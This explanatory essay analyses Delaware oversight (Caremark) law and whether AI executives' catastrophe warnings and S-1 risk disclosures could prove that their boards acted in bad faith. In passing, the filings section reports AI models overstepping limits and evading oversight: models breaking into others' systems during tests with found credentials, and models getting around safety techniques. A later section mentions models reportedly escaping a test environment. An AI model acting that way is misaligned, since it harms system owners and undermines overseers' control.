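# AI executives' public warnings of catastrophe as evidence that their boards knowingly disregarded the risk

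## The duty of corporate oversight and how stockholders enforce it

Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the duty of oversight requires directors to make a good-faith effort to learn of serious dangers to their company and forbids them from knowingly ignoring warnings that reach them. Stockholders can sue directors who breach this duty by bringing an oversight claim, also called a Caremark claim after the 1996 decision that first described it. The duty has drawn new attention because leaders of several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have said publicly that their technology could kill very large numbers of people or everyone. According to an analysis from Stanford Law School, no stockholder had brought an oversight claim over loss of control of AI by August 2026, so any prediction of how one would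 fare has to rely on cases about ice cream, banking and social media.

Suppose the chief executive of a frontier developer tells an interviewer there is a one-in-four chance that things go very badly. A month later the board approves the next model. The model causes a disaster, the company pays billions in settlements, and a pension fund that owns shares sues the directors, using the interview as its first exhibit. Whether the interview proves the fund's case depends on what the fund must prove and about whom, and Delaware law makes the case harder to prove than a lay reader would expect.

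### What directors owe, and who can sue them

Directors and officers are fiduciaries, who manage something that belongs to others. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* says the position requires an "other regarding mindset", in which the manager puts the owner's interests first. Delaware courts divide the obligation into a duty of care, which concerns whether directors inform themselves and deliberate attentively, and a duty of loyalty, which concerns whose interests they serve. In judging either, a court starts from the business judgment rule, the presumption that directors decided in good faith and on an informed basis. A terrible outcome does not rebut that presumption.

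If a breach of duty costs the company money, the legal claim belongs to the company. The board ordinarily decides whether the company sues, and it seldom votes to sue itself. A derivative suit lets a stockholder sue on the company's behalf, usually against the company's own directors or officers, and any money recovered goes to the company. The pension fund in the example would gain only through the value of its shares, and the victims of the disaster would gain nothing from this suit. Open Casebook's *Shareholder Litigation* describes the dilemma for the courts. Without such suits, fiduciary duties would have little force, but the suits are expensive, chiefly because depositions take up directors' and managers' time, and a defendant can bear much of that expense even in a case that never reaches trial. Courts therefore reward successful plaintiffs' lawyers generously and make derivative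 suits hard to start.

### Why only bad faith is left

In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, were liable for approving its sale after a short meeting and with little study of the price. The decision alarmed boards, and the legislature responded the next year by adding Section 102(b)(7) to the state's corporation statute. Under that section, a company's charter may free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, a protection called exculpation. Almost all large companies adopted it, but it does not cover disloyalty or bad faith.

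Exculpation does not bar oversight claims, because courts treat them as claims of disloyalty. ACC Docket's *Managing Caremark Risks*, a guide for company lawyers, adds that in most circumstances the company cannot indemnify the defendants, and that common limits in directors' insurance may leave them partly exposed. Defendants can therefore be personally liable, but only if they had a particular state of mind.

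A hypothetical example shows how blameworthy that state of mind is. A statute requires a developer to test, before release, whether each new model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Staff skip the test, the company releases the model, and people die.

- **Negligence.** The directors had a safety report in front of them with a line showing that the test was missing. A careful director would have noticed it, and they did not.
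- **Gross negligence.** They approved the release in twenty minutes, with no report before them and no question about testing.
- **Recklessness.** They suspected that staff had skipped the test, thought the danger real, and voted for release without finding out.
- **Bad faith.** The head of safety told them that nobody had run the test and that the statute required it. They understood that they had to stop the release, and let it go ahead because a delay would have lost a contract.

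A charter's exculpation clause protects a negligent or grossly negligent board. It does not protect the board that took the contract, because that board knew its duty and chose to neglect it. The reckless board is harder to classify. Delaware judges often define gross negligence as reckless indifference, which would bring that board under the clause. A plaintiff would answer that directors who strongly suspect a violation and decide not to look have consciously disregarded their duty. The one-in-four remark shows awareness of a danger, and one of the main disputes in applying this law to AI is whether such awareness can substitute for awareness of a neglected duty.

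### From Caremark to Blue Bell

The claim takes its name from Caremark International, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after investigations into payments its employees had made to doctors who referred patients. Stockholders sued the directors for letting this happen. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting such problems to them. He also called the theory "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Allen was approving a settlement, and the parties had not litigated the point before him.

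His standard became settled law ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Employees of AmSouth, a bank, had failed to file reports of suspicious transactions, and the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties. Carroll notes in a summary of the case, also titled *Stone v. Ritter*, that the employees had failed to follow existing policies and that regulators did not penalise the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal of the stockholders' suit. According to a memorandum by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable*, the court also made good faith a condition of loyalty rather than a separate third duty. A director who knowingly fails to do the job can therefore be disloyal without gaining personally.

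*Stone* also set out the two branches of the claim. On the no-system branch, the directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". On the red-flag branch, they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it or ignored its reports. A red flag is a warning that reached the directors and showed such a clear need to act that ignoring it implies they consciously disregarded their duty. Both branches require bad faith. Gibson Dunn (2006), another law firm, quoted the court as holding that, where no red flag appeared, judges must measure good faith by the directors' efforts to set up a reasonable reporting system, not by hindsight about what an employee did.

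For over two decades after *Caremark*, courts rarely let such claims proceed. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived one in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Ice cream contaminated with listeria from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people, and a stockholder, Jack Marchand, used his right to inspect the company's books and records before suing. He alleged that management had received ten listeria reports in the year before the outbreak and that the board's minutes for that year never mentioned them (VanHofwegen, *Marchand v. Barnhill*). Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety and no regular process for bringing the subject to the directors. Chief Justice Leo Strine held that the alleged facts supported an inference that the board "failed to implement any system to monitor Blue Bell's food safety performance" (quoted in Pusey 2019, *Stockholder Suit Against Blue Bell Revived*).

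In that ruling, the court took the complaint's allegations as true and decided that they were enough for the case to proceed. It did not find that any director had acted in bad faith. Most of the law on oversight comes from rulings at this stage, because so few cases get further.

*Marchand* also introduced the idea of "mission critical" risk. Food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, and later decisions call for more rigorous board oversight of such risks. Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* notes that the Delaware courts have not clearly defined which risks count, and considers it plausible that an AI application could qualify. The argument is easy to make for a company whose business is building AI models, though no court has ruled on it. Mission critical status would not relax the mental state that plaintiffs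 must prove. Corporate law scholar Pierluigi Matera argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI changes how a board shows its good faith, through records of validation, review and follow-up, but does not change the standard of liability. He writes mostly about companies that use AI to monitor themselves, but his point about the standard also applies to companies that build AI.

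### Getting past the board: demand futility

Before any of this comes to trial, the stockholder has to explain why the court should take the decision to sue away from the board. The default is that the stockholder must first ask the directors to bring the claim, a request that lawyers call a demand. Demand futility is the exception. The Delaware Supreme Court restated the test in 2021 in a suit over a plan to restructure Facebook's shares that would have kept Mark Zuckerberg in control while he gave stock away. The opinion, in Midpage's *United Food and Commercial Workers*, directs courts to put three questions about each director in turn:

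1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half the board, the stockholder may sue without first asking the board to. The complaint must plead particular facts, not just general suspicion, and the plaintiff has to find those facts before discovery, the stage at which each side can compel the other to produce documents and testimony.

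Facebook's board had nine members, so the plaintiff, a pension fund, had to raise a reasonable doubt about the impartiality of five. The fund conceded that two were impartial, and Facebook did not defend the impartiality of three others, including Zuckerberg. The fund therefore had to disqualify two of the remaining four. It alleged that Reed Hastings's company, Netflix, bought advertisements from Facebook, that Hastings and Zuckerberg gave to the same charitable fund, and that Peter Thiel was Zuckerberg's close friend and mentor. The court held that the fund had raised no reasonable doubt about Hastings, Thiel or a third director, and so ended the case without deciding whether the share plan had been a breach of duty.

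Under the same opinion, plaintiffs can no longer avoid making a demand on the board, as they sometimes had, by alleging carelessness for which the charter shields directors from damages. A director who cannot owe damages has little to fear from the suit. The court accepted that an impartial board may therefore decline to pursue even a claim that would probably succeed.

For an oversight claim, the second question usually decides the matter, so the court has to consider bad faith at the very start of the case. The pension fund suing the AI developer would need particular facts suggesting that at least half the directors probably acted in bad faith, or were beholden to someone who did. An interview with the chief executive bears directly on only one director, so on a nine-member board the fund would still need such facts about four others. This is an inference from the rule, which no court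 has applied to facts like these.

### How rarely these claims succeed

Weinstein, Richter and Epstein write in *2024 Caremark Developments* that the Court of Chancery historically dismissed oversight claims "almost always" at the pleading stage. They attribute this to the need to show both bad faith and demand futility. The few claims that have survived in recent years generally involved egregious facts and an extreme corporate trauma, usually with loss of life or damage to health. Corporate trauma is the serious loss to the company that the claim must trace to the directors' failure, and even a large loss doesn't guarantee that a claim will survive. Centene, a health insurer, paid more than $500 million to settle claims over an illegal scheme by some of its officers, but ACC Docket reports that the court dismissed the suit against its directors in 2024.

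In the Walgreens case of the same year, the claim failed because the board had responded to the problem, though slowly. The pharmacy chain had programmed its software to dispense insulin pens by the full box, whatever the prescription, and paid $209.2 million to settle with the government. Its audit committee met six times between April and October 2017 and heard about the problem each time, yet the company did not fix the software until April 2018. The stockholders said this was too little and too late, a grievance the court called "incompatible with bad faith". In August 2026 the same court dismissed a second round of oversight claims against Boeing's directors. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, describes that ruling from the side of the defence, which their firm conducted.

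Some claims do survive motions to dismiss. In December 2023 the Delaware Supreme Court revived one against the directors of AmerisourceBergen, a drug wholesaler, over its part in the opioid crisis. More recently, a Delaware court refused to dismiss a no-system claim against the directors of Teligent. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* explains that the demand rule did not apply there, so the plaintiff had to show only that a breach was reasonably conceivable, a much lower standard than the pension fund would face.

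The best-known oversight case to survive a motion to dismiss is the Meta case, which survived in 2023. Stockholders alleged that Zuckerberg and other leaders had ignored warnings about users' privacy before the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that exploited Facebook data. They also alleged that the board had agreed to a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission to shield Zuckerberg from personal liability. The directors answered that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the company and that Facebook had since spent over $8 billion on its privacy programme. The legal scholar Carliss Chatman, interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Meta Trial Over Cambridge Analytica Scandal Tests Chancery Court*, thought the government's fine may have been crucial to the claims' survival. She thought the defendants' fame probably helped too, because leaders who become part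 of the brand seem to the public more aware and more involved than ordinary executives. This is a commentator's reading of the ruling, but plaintiffs suing an outspoken AI executive would use it.

Trial began on 16 July 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), this was the first oversight claim to reach trial, and the stockholders wanted the defendants to repay $8 billion personally. The parties settled at the start of the second day, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify. The amount, which became public that November, was $190 million, less than a fortieth of the demand. Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025) notes that the money goes to the company, not to investors. The Court of Chancery approved the deal the following spring, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that insurers would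 pay under it. The case is good evidence that an oversight claim can become expensive, but the court never ruled on whether anyone had acted in bad faith, so it does not show what stockholders must prove to win.

*Marchand*, the case against Blue Bell's directors, went to trial in February 2026, more than a decade after the outbreak, and the trial ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, but noted that their testimony about how warnings did or did not reach the board had surprised the court.

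### Which AI companies this law covers

American courts generally judge directors' duties by the law of the state where the company is incorporated, regardless of where it has its offices. Anthropic, OpenAI's operating company, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta are Delaware corporations. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that Meta was still defending a suit in the Court of Chancery in November 2026, over a plan to create nonvoting shares. SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Texas law would govern a suit against its directors.

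Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are also public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people their conduct affects. Their directors therefore have a legal reason to consider the risk of a catastrophe that would mainly harm outsiders. Public benefit status does not give those outsiders a right to sue over a breach of the duty to balance these interests, and a stockholder bringing an oversight claim would still have to prove bad faith.

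## What AI leaders have said about catastrophe, and what each statement asserts

The one-in-four remark in the example above has a real counterpart. On 17 September 2025, an interviewer at a conference in Washington asked Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and sits on its board, for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Amodei said he hated the term. He then said, "I think there's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly," and put the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75%.

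Leaders of AI companies have made at least five kinds of statement about catastrophe: personal estimates, general warnings, admissions about their own methods, disclosures in company filings, and calls for someone to restrain the industry. Some are statements of fact and others are guesses about the future. Many concern AI as a whole rather than the speaker's product, and only a few point to anything a board could do, which makes them harder for a stockholder's lawyer to present as confessions.

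### Personal estimates

An extinction estimate is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Amodei's is the best known, and it is much less specific than a claim that Anthropic's own model has a 25% chance of killing everyone.

The interviewer asked about the destruction of humanity, but Amodei answered about things going badly, which is a broader outcome. His two figures add up to 100%, so the 25% has to cover every future that he would not call really good. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interprets the phrase to include badly misused AI and threats to "societal systems", but that is the reporter's interpretation. His answer also allows for more causes, since things could go badly because of a rival's model or a foreign government's. Amodei attached no date or condition, so he may have meant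 the world on its present course, or the world after companies and governments have taken the precautions he expects of them.

As an invented example, suppose Amodei thought that two in five of the bad futures end in extinction, and that an Anthropic model would be the cause in a quarter of those. His estimate of the chance that an Anthropic model kills everyone would be 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 2.5%. That is a tenth of the 25% in the headlines, though still appalling for a product.

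Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed in California in November 2026, collects many of these statements. The plaintiffs allege that the companies put "intolerably high odds" on "their creations" causing devastation, up to the death of every human being. They count Amodei's 25% as an example, though he did not mention Anthropic's creations. They add that the threat he described includes a large biological attack, but the news report they cite for this is from July 2023, two years before he gave the number.

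Amodei's own figure has changed over time, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives his range as 10% to 25%. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's dangers, Amodei (2026) told readers that nothing in it was meant "to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

Other leaders have been no more exact. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios. In July 2025, after releasing the model Grok 4, he said AI would most likely turn out well and that, if it did not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave no number. He called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but described himself as optimistic.

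The most precise claim from someone in charge of the work came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend.) In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, but he did not name a company.

Paul Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board when he gave his estimate, though he was speaking as a private citizen. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises it as a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, that within a year there could be a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano was estimating what AI will be able to do, not what it will do.

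All these numbers are opinions about an unprecedented event, so there is no track record to check them against. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who works for none of these companies, has called 10% over twenty years reasonable and has also said he thinks the risk is above 50%. A sincere estimate shows that the speaker thought the danger was real when he gave it. But a director who heard "25%" would not know from that number which model to hold back or which test to order.

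### General warnings

Many earlier statements included no probability estimates. The California complaint quotes several of them, and the Capital Brief opinion piece *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* quotes others.

| Speaker | Date and setting | Words | What the speaker asserted | Quoted in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | October 2014 | Developing AI is like "summoning the demon" | A comparison, with no forecast | Irreplaceable Education Fund |
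| Sam Altman | Blog post, February 2015 | "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | An opinion that ranks superhuman AI above other threats | Irreplaceable Education Fund |
| Sam Altman | Conference, 2015 | AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | A forecast, perhaps a joke | Capital Brief |
| Sam Altman | StrictlyVC podcast, 2023 | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" | How bad the worst case is, not how likely | Capital Brief |
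| Elon Musk | April 2023 | AI has the potential for "civilization destruction" | A possibility | Irreplaceable Education Fund |
| Google DeepMind | Research paper, April 2025 | Harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" | A possibility, from AI that might match humans by 2030 | Irreplaceable Education Fund |

Altman made both of the 2015 remarks before he helped found OpenAI that December, so neither can be about an OpenAI product. The conference remark appears in two versions, one ending with "there'll be great companies" and the other with "there will be great companies created". The complaint also quotes a 2016 magazine profile in which Altman talked about prepping for survival, but it cuts words and changes endings. Anyone using these lines as evidence of what Altman believed would need the recordings.

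The warning with the strongest backing is a one-sentence statement from May 2023, reprinted in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). Its signatories, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. This judgement about priorities presupposes that the risk is more than negligible. The signatories gave no probability or cause, and they assigned the task of reducing the risk to the world as a whole.

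Bensinger and his co-authors work at or with MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI. They make a far stronger claim than the 2023 statement does, because they expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Altman and Amodei did not commit themselves to that claim by signing the 2023 statement.

### Admissions about the company's own methods

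On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Hubinger replied within a day that Coxon was correct. In his post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, "but we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...", and that the company was "not clearly on track to" do so.

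Hubinger's statement is a different sort of evidence from a probability. He was describing the current state of his employer's work in his own area of responsibility, and he was in a position to know. A board can act on such a statement by asking for the plan, funding more work on it, or requiring one before the company trains more powerful models.

But Hubinger's admission is narrower than many retellings of it. Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. This paraphrase drops his "yet" and replaces solving alignment with controlling systems, which a company might manage without it. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) points out that most headlines also left out his caveat that the risk from current models is low. So he admitted to lacking a solution for systems that do not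 exist yet, without saying that Anthropic was selling a product it believed could kill everyone.

None of this was new inside the company. Ten months earlier Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), had published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a version of a document he wrote for colleagues. He thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. He thanked Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, two of Anthropic's co-founders, among others, for comments.

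Coxon and a third researcher, Samuel Marks, made claims about what other people believe. Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Coxon wrote that executives tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. If he is right, the public record understates these leaders' fear. But neither man named an executive or quoted a private conversation, so for now their statements would mainly give a plaintiff a reason to request documents.

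### Company filings

Before a company first sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement, Form S-1, that lists whatever might hurt an investment. The company's directors sign it. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages cover risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX's S-1 had 38 pages on risks.

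The most quoted passage concerns "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) printed the whole sentence, which is heavily hedged. Anthropic wrote that concerns "have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders about "sufficiently advanced AI systems", whoever builds them. Such systems could pose these risks if people develop and run them without appropriate safeguards, particularly if someone misuses them or lets them act with great autonomy. Read literally, the sentence asserts only that people inside and outside Anthropic are worried. ABC News nevertheless ran the story under a line in which Anthropic says that "its products" could pose the risk. By contrast, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, objected in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that existential risk appears briefly and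 "only in the passive voice".

Other passages are much plainer, and a plaintiff might find them more useful. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that in one case a model used a password it had discovered to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to escape oversight. It also stated that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, and that people have already got around its safeguards. These are unconditional reports of things that have happened with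 Anthropic's own products, so a board can ask what staff changed after each one.

Some statements fall in between and forecast how much control the company will have over its own work. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its safety research. Nolan reports that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that Anthropic expects its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a warning that the company might not notice a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred". These warnings describe what might happen, but a board that reads them learns which measurements to ask for.

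Anthropic also warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be so large that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover it. The California plaintiffs cite this from an amendment dated 10 November 2026 and present it as something Anthropic said that week, but Nolan had quoted the same point from the original filing in October. The warning is about the size of the loss if a catastrophe happens, not how likely one is or whether an Anthropic model would cause it.

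### Calls for outside restraint

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to Fortune, the letter came just after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment.

Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, listed loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as risks and wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He also called building the technology too fast "reckless". That is an opinion about what the industry ought to do, and a lawyer would notice the word "reckless", because a company that calls speed reckless and keeps up its own speed would have to explain why. Amodei's explanation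 in the essay is that not building the technology at all would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, is the most relevant to what a board can do. In it he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, what safeguards they install, and whether they hold it back "when something looks wrong". This makes the 25% harder to read as a confession, because in his view the risk is not inherent in the product and good choices can lower it. But a plaintiff could also cite the essay, unlike the 25% figure, as the chief executive's own list of the decisions on which the risk depends, and directors would then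 have trouble arguing that they could have done nothing.

Most of the restraint proposed in these appeals depends on what others do. Mowshowitz interpreted the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Christiano makes a more concrete proposal that a board could vote on immediately. He wants the laboratories to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

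### The reading that it is all marketing

Many critics think the warnings are sales talk. They argue that saying a product might end the world makes it sound very powerful, which helps the company's valuation, and that frightened governments may write rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow.

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) gives the most developed version. Kayser-Bril writes that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI companies draw attention away from present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, by talking about future ones. He offers three pieces of evidence. First, several executives, including Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, and none of them observed it. Second, the warnings arrived while the European Union was negotiating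 its AI Act, and by that September the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction statement and praising the companies' voluntary rules. Third, he says Musk had used the same tactic before, when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop a high-speed railway in California.

Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market.

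This evidence shows that the warnings were convenient, but not that the speakers disbelieved them. The broken moratorium is the most telling item, but it has several possible explanations. Executives who call for a pause and then carry on may never have believed in the danger, may have believed in it but decided that stopping alone was pointless, or may have believed in it and gone ahead for the money. The last explanation is close to what a stockholder would be trying to prove.

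The evidence on the other side is also uneven. Altman's 2015 warnings predate his company but not his interest in technology investment. Hubinger wrote his 2025 document for colleagues, not customers. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). That is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but weak evidence that Amodei is. State of AI's article points out that no bank preparing a share sale wants headlines in which the client's head of alignment science admits to having no plan.

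The computer scientist Cal Newport is highly sceptical of the danger, but he doesn't think AI leaders' warnings are a sales pitch. He guesses that Altman, Amodei and many of their staff hold something like a religious faith that superintelligence will "either heal the world or destroy it". If he is right, their statements reflect what they sincerely believe, but are poor evidence that the danger is real.

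Whether the warnings were sincere matters a great deal to an oversight claim, because the plaintiff would use them to show what a defendant believed. If Amodei's 25% was a slogan, it does not show that he was aware of a danger, let alone that his fellow directors were. Critics who call the executives insincere are therefore unintentionally giving the defence an argument. It would be awkward to use, because an executive who testified that he had not meant his warnings would be admitting that he misled the public, and perhaps the investors who bought shares on a prospectus that repeats the concern. No court has had to consider such a defence from an AI company.

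Reading the warnings as marketing also casts the most doubt on probabilities and talk of demons, because the speaker loses nothing by offering them and nobody can check them. It casts little doubt on Hubinger's admission, which was bad for business. The four models broke into other people's systems regardless of what anyone at Anthropic believed or was trying to sell.

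## When a warning counts as a red flag

A stockholder who wants to use any of these statements against a board has to show that the statement was a red flag, and Delaware judges apply that label sparingly. The most detailed recent example is *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. Boeing's directors had read years of reports about manufacturing problems before part of an aircraft blew off in flight. On 13 August 2026, Morgan Zurn held that none of those reports was a red flag and dismissed the suit.

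### The Boeing door plug

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off an Alaska Airlines plane at 15,000 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Investigators traced the accident to four missing bolts. Boeing's supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets. To replace the rivets, Boeing workers removed the bolts and opened the plug, then closed it without putting the bolts back. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs, and nobody inspected the work or recorded that the bolts had been removed.

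The Federal Aviation Administration capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and alleged 97 failures to comply with its rules. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken an agreement it made after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Three public pension funds then sued 25 current and former Boeing directors and officers.

The board had been paying attention to safety. The settlement of an earlier oversight suit over the two crashes had required a new Aerospace Safety Committee. Its members were independent directors with relevant expertise, and it met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The committee received a register of safety and quality risks, reports on in-flight incidents, and updates on the channel employees used to raise concerns. The Audit Committee received a yearly report on compliance risks, and the full board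 discussed safety at every meeting.

The pension funds obtained these papers before suing and based their case on them. Ninety-five pages of the complaint recount what the directors had read. The funds argued that there had been dozens of red flags, including nearly every update about manufacturing risk.

### Why the Boeing warnings failed

Zurn did not lay out a numbered test. She drew her requirements from earlier decisions, and three partners at a law firm, Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, arrange them under four heads:

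1. The warning must show a clear need to act.
2. The directors must have seen it.
3. It must imply misconduct similar to what later caused the harm.
4. It must concern more than routine business risk.

Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) gives a shorter test with the same substance. The warning must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company and relate closely to the harm, and the directors must consciously ignore it. Each Boeing warning failed at least one of these requirements.

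Many of the reports described routine business risk. The directors knew that Boeing had come out of the pandemic with an inexperienced workforce, that defective parts kept needing repair, and that delays forced workers to finish some jobs out of sequence. Although the inexperience was obviously relevant to the accident, Zurn treated it as a general risk of running a large manufacturer. Judges defer to directors on such risks, but not on breaches of law. She wrote that updates about business risks may be "evidence that the reporting system is working as it should".

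The warning most closely related to the accident did not count as a red flag because the directors had not seen enough of it. Boeing's workers had made no record of removing the bolts, and the FAA had taken numerous actions since 2019 over the company's policy on removals. But the directors learned from the yearly compliance reports only that Boeing had received investigation letters and formal notices. The funds did not allege that the directors knew what the notices were about.

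The directors did know about faulty "stamping", in which employees wrongly certify that a manufacturing step or inspection is complete. Reports in 2022 and 2023 placed it in a high-priority category. Management had studied the causes, retrained staff and simplified instructions, but the problem had stayed "steady" since 2021 and the remedies had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn concluded that the directors were reading about a problem management was working on, so the board did not have to step in.

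Other reports had too little to do with the accident to count as red flags. They covered debris left inside aircraft, unapproved parts, poor control of tools, and alleged retaliation against staff who act as safety inspectors. The funds did not allege that any of these had contributed to the blowout, only that each could make flying less safe. Zurn quoted an earlier decision: "General risks are not 'red flags' of a specific corporate trauma."

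The judge agreed with the defendants' objection to the whole complaint, that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". She thought the funds' theory could turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty", and wrote that the complaint described yellow flags at most.

Two further arguments failed, and both have counterparts in AI. The funds said that the board had approved production targets Boeing could not meet safely or legally. Zurn treated the targets as business decisions and noted that, by the funds' own account, Boeing had sometimes pushed them back because of defects or regulators' orders. A frontier developer's release dates would probably get the same deference if the board had shown it was willing to delay them. The funds also noted that a federal court had allowed claims about Boeing's statements to investors to proceed. Zurn answered that those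 claims concerned what the company disclosed about its oversight, while the case before her concerned the oversight itself. A plaintiff relying on an AI executive's interviews would likewise have to connect those public statements to the board's oversight.

Yim and his co-authors think Zurn took a narrower view of red flags than other judges have recently. They also list facts that made the case easy for the defence: the board was several years into a safety overhaul, there was no sign that it had deliberately delayed complying with the law, and nobody was seriously hurt in the accident.

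### Why the Regions Bank warning succeeded

Less than a year earlier, in *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick had let a claim proceed against directors of Regions Bank, an Alabama lender. From August 2018 to July 2021, the bank charged overdraft fees on purchases that customers had enough money for when it authorised them. Suppose a customer with $100 buys shoes for $60, and the bank authorises the payment. Before it settles, a $70 bill leaves her with $30. The $60 payment then takes the account $30 below zero, and the bank charges her a fee. The federal consumer finance regulator found the practice illegal, and in 2022 Regions paid $191 million, including about $141 million returned to customers.

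A stockholder, Katherine Brewer, presented a long list of supposed red flags, and McCormick rejected most of them:

- **Public information.** Regulators had criticised such fees in a 2016 webinar and a 2019 publication, and other banks had paid hundreds of millions of dollars over their overdraft practices. Brewer had not shown that Regions' directors learned of any of this. McCormick allowed it to support inferences from what they did read, but not to count as a red flag.
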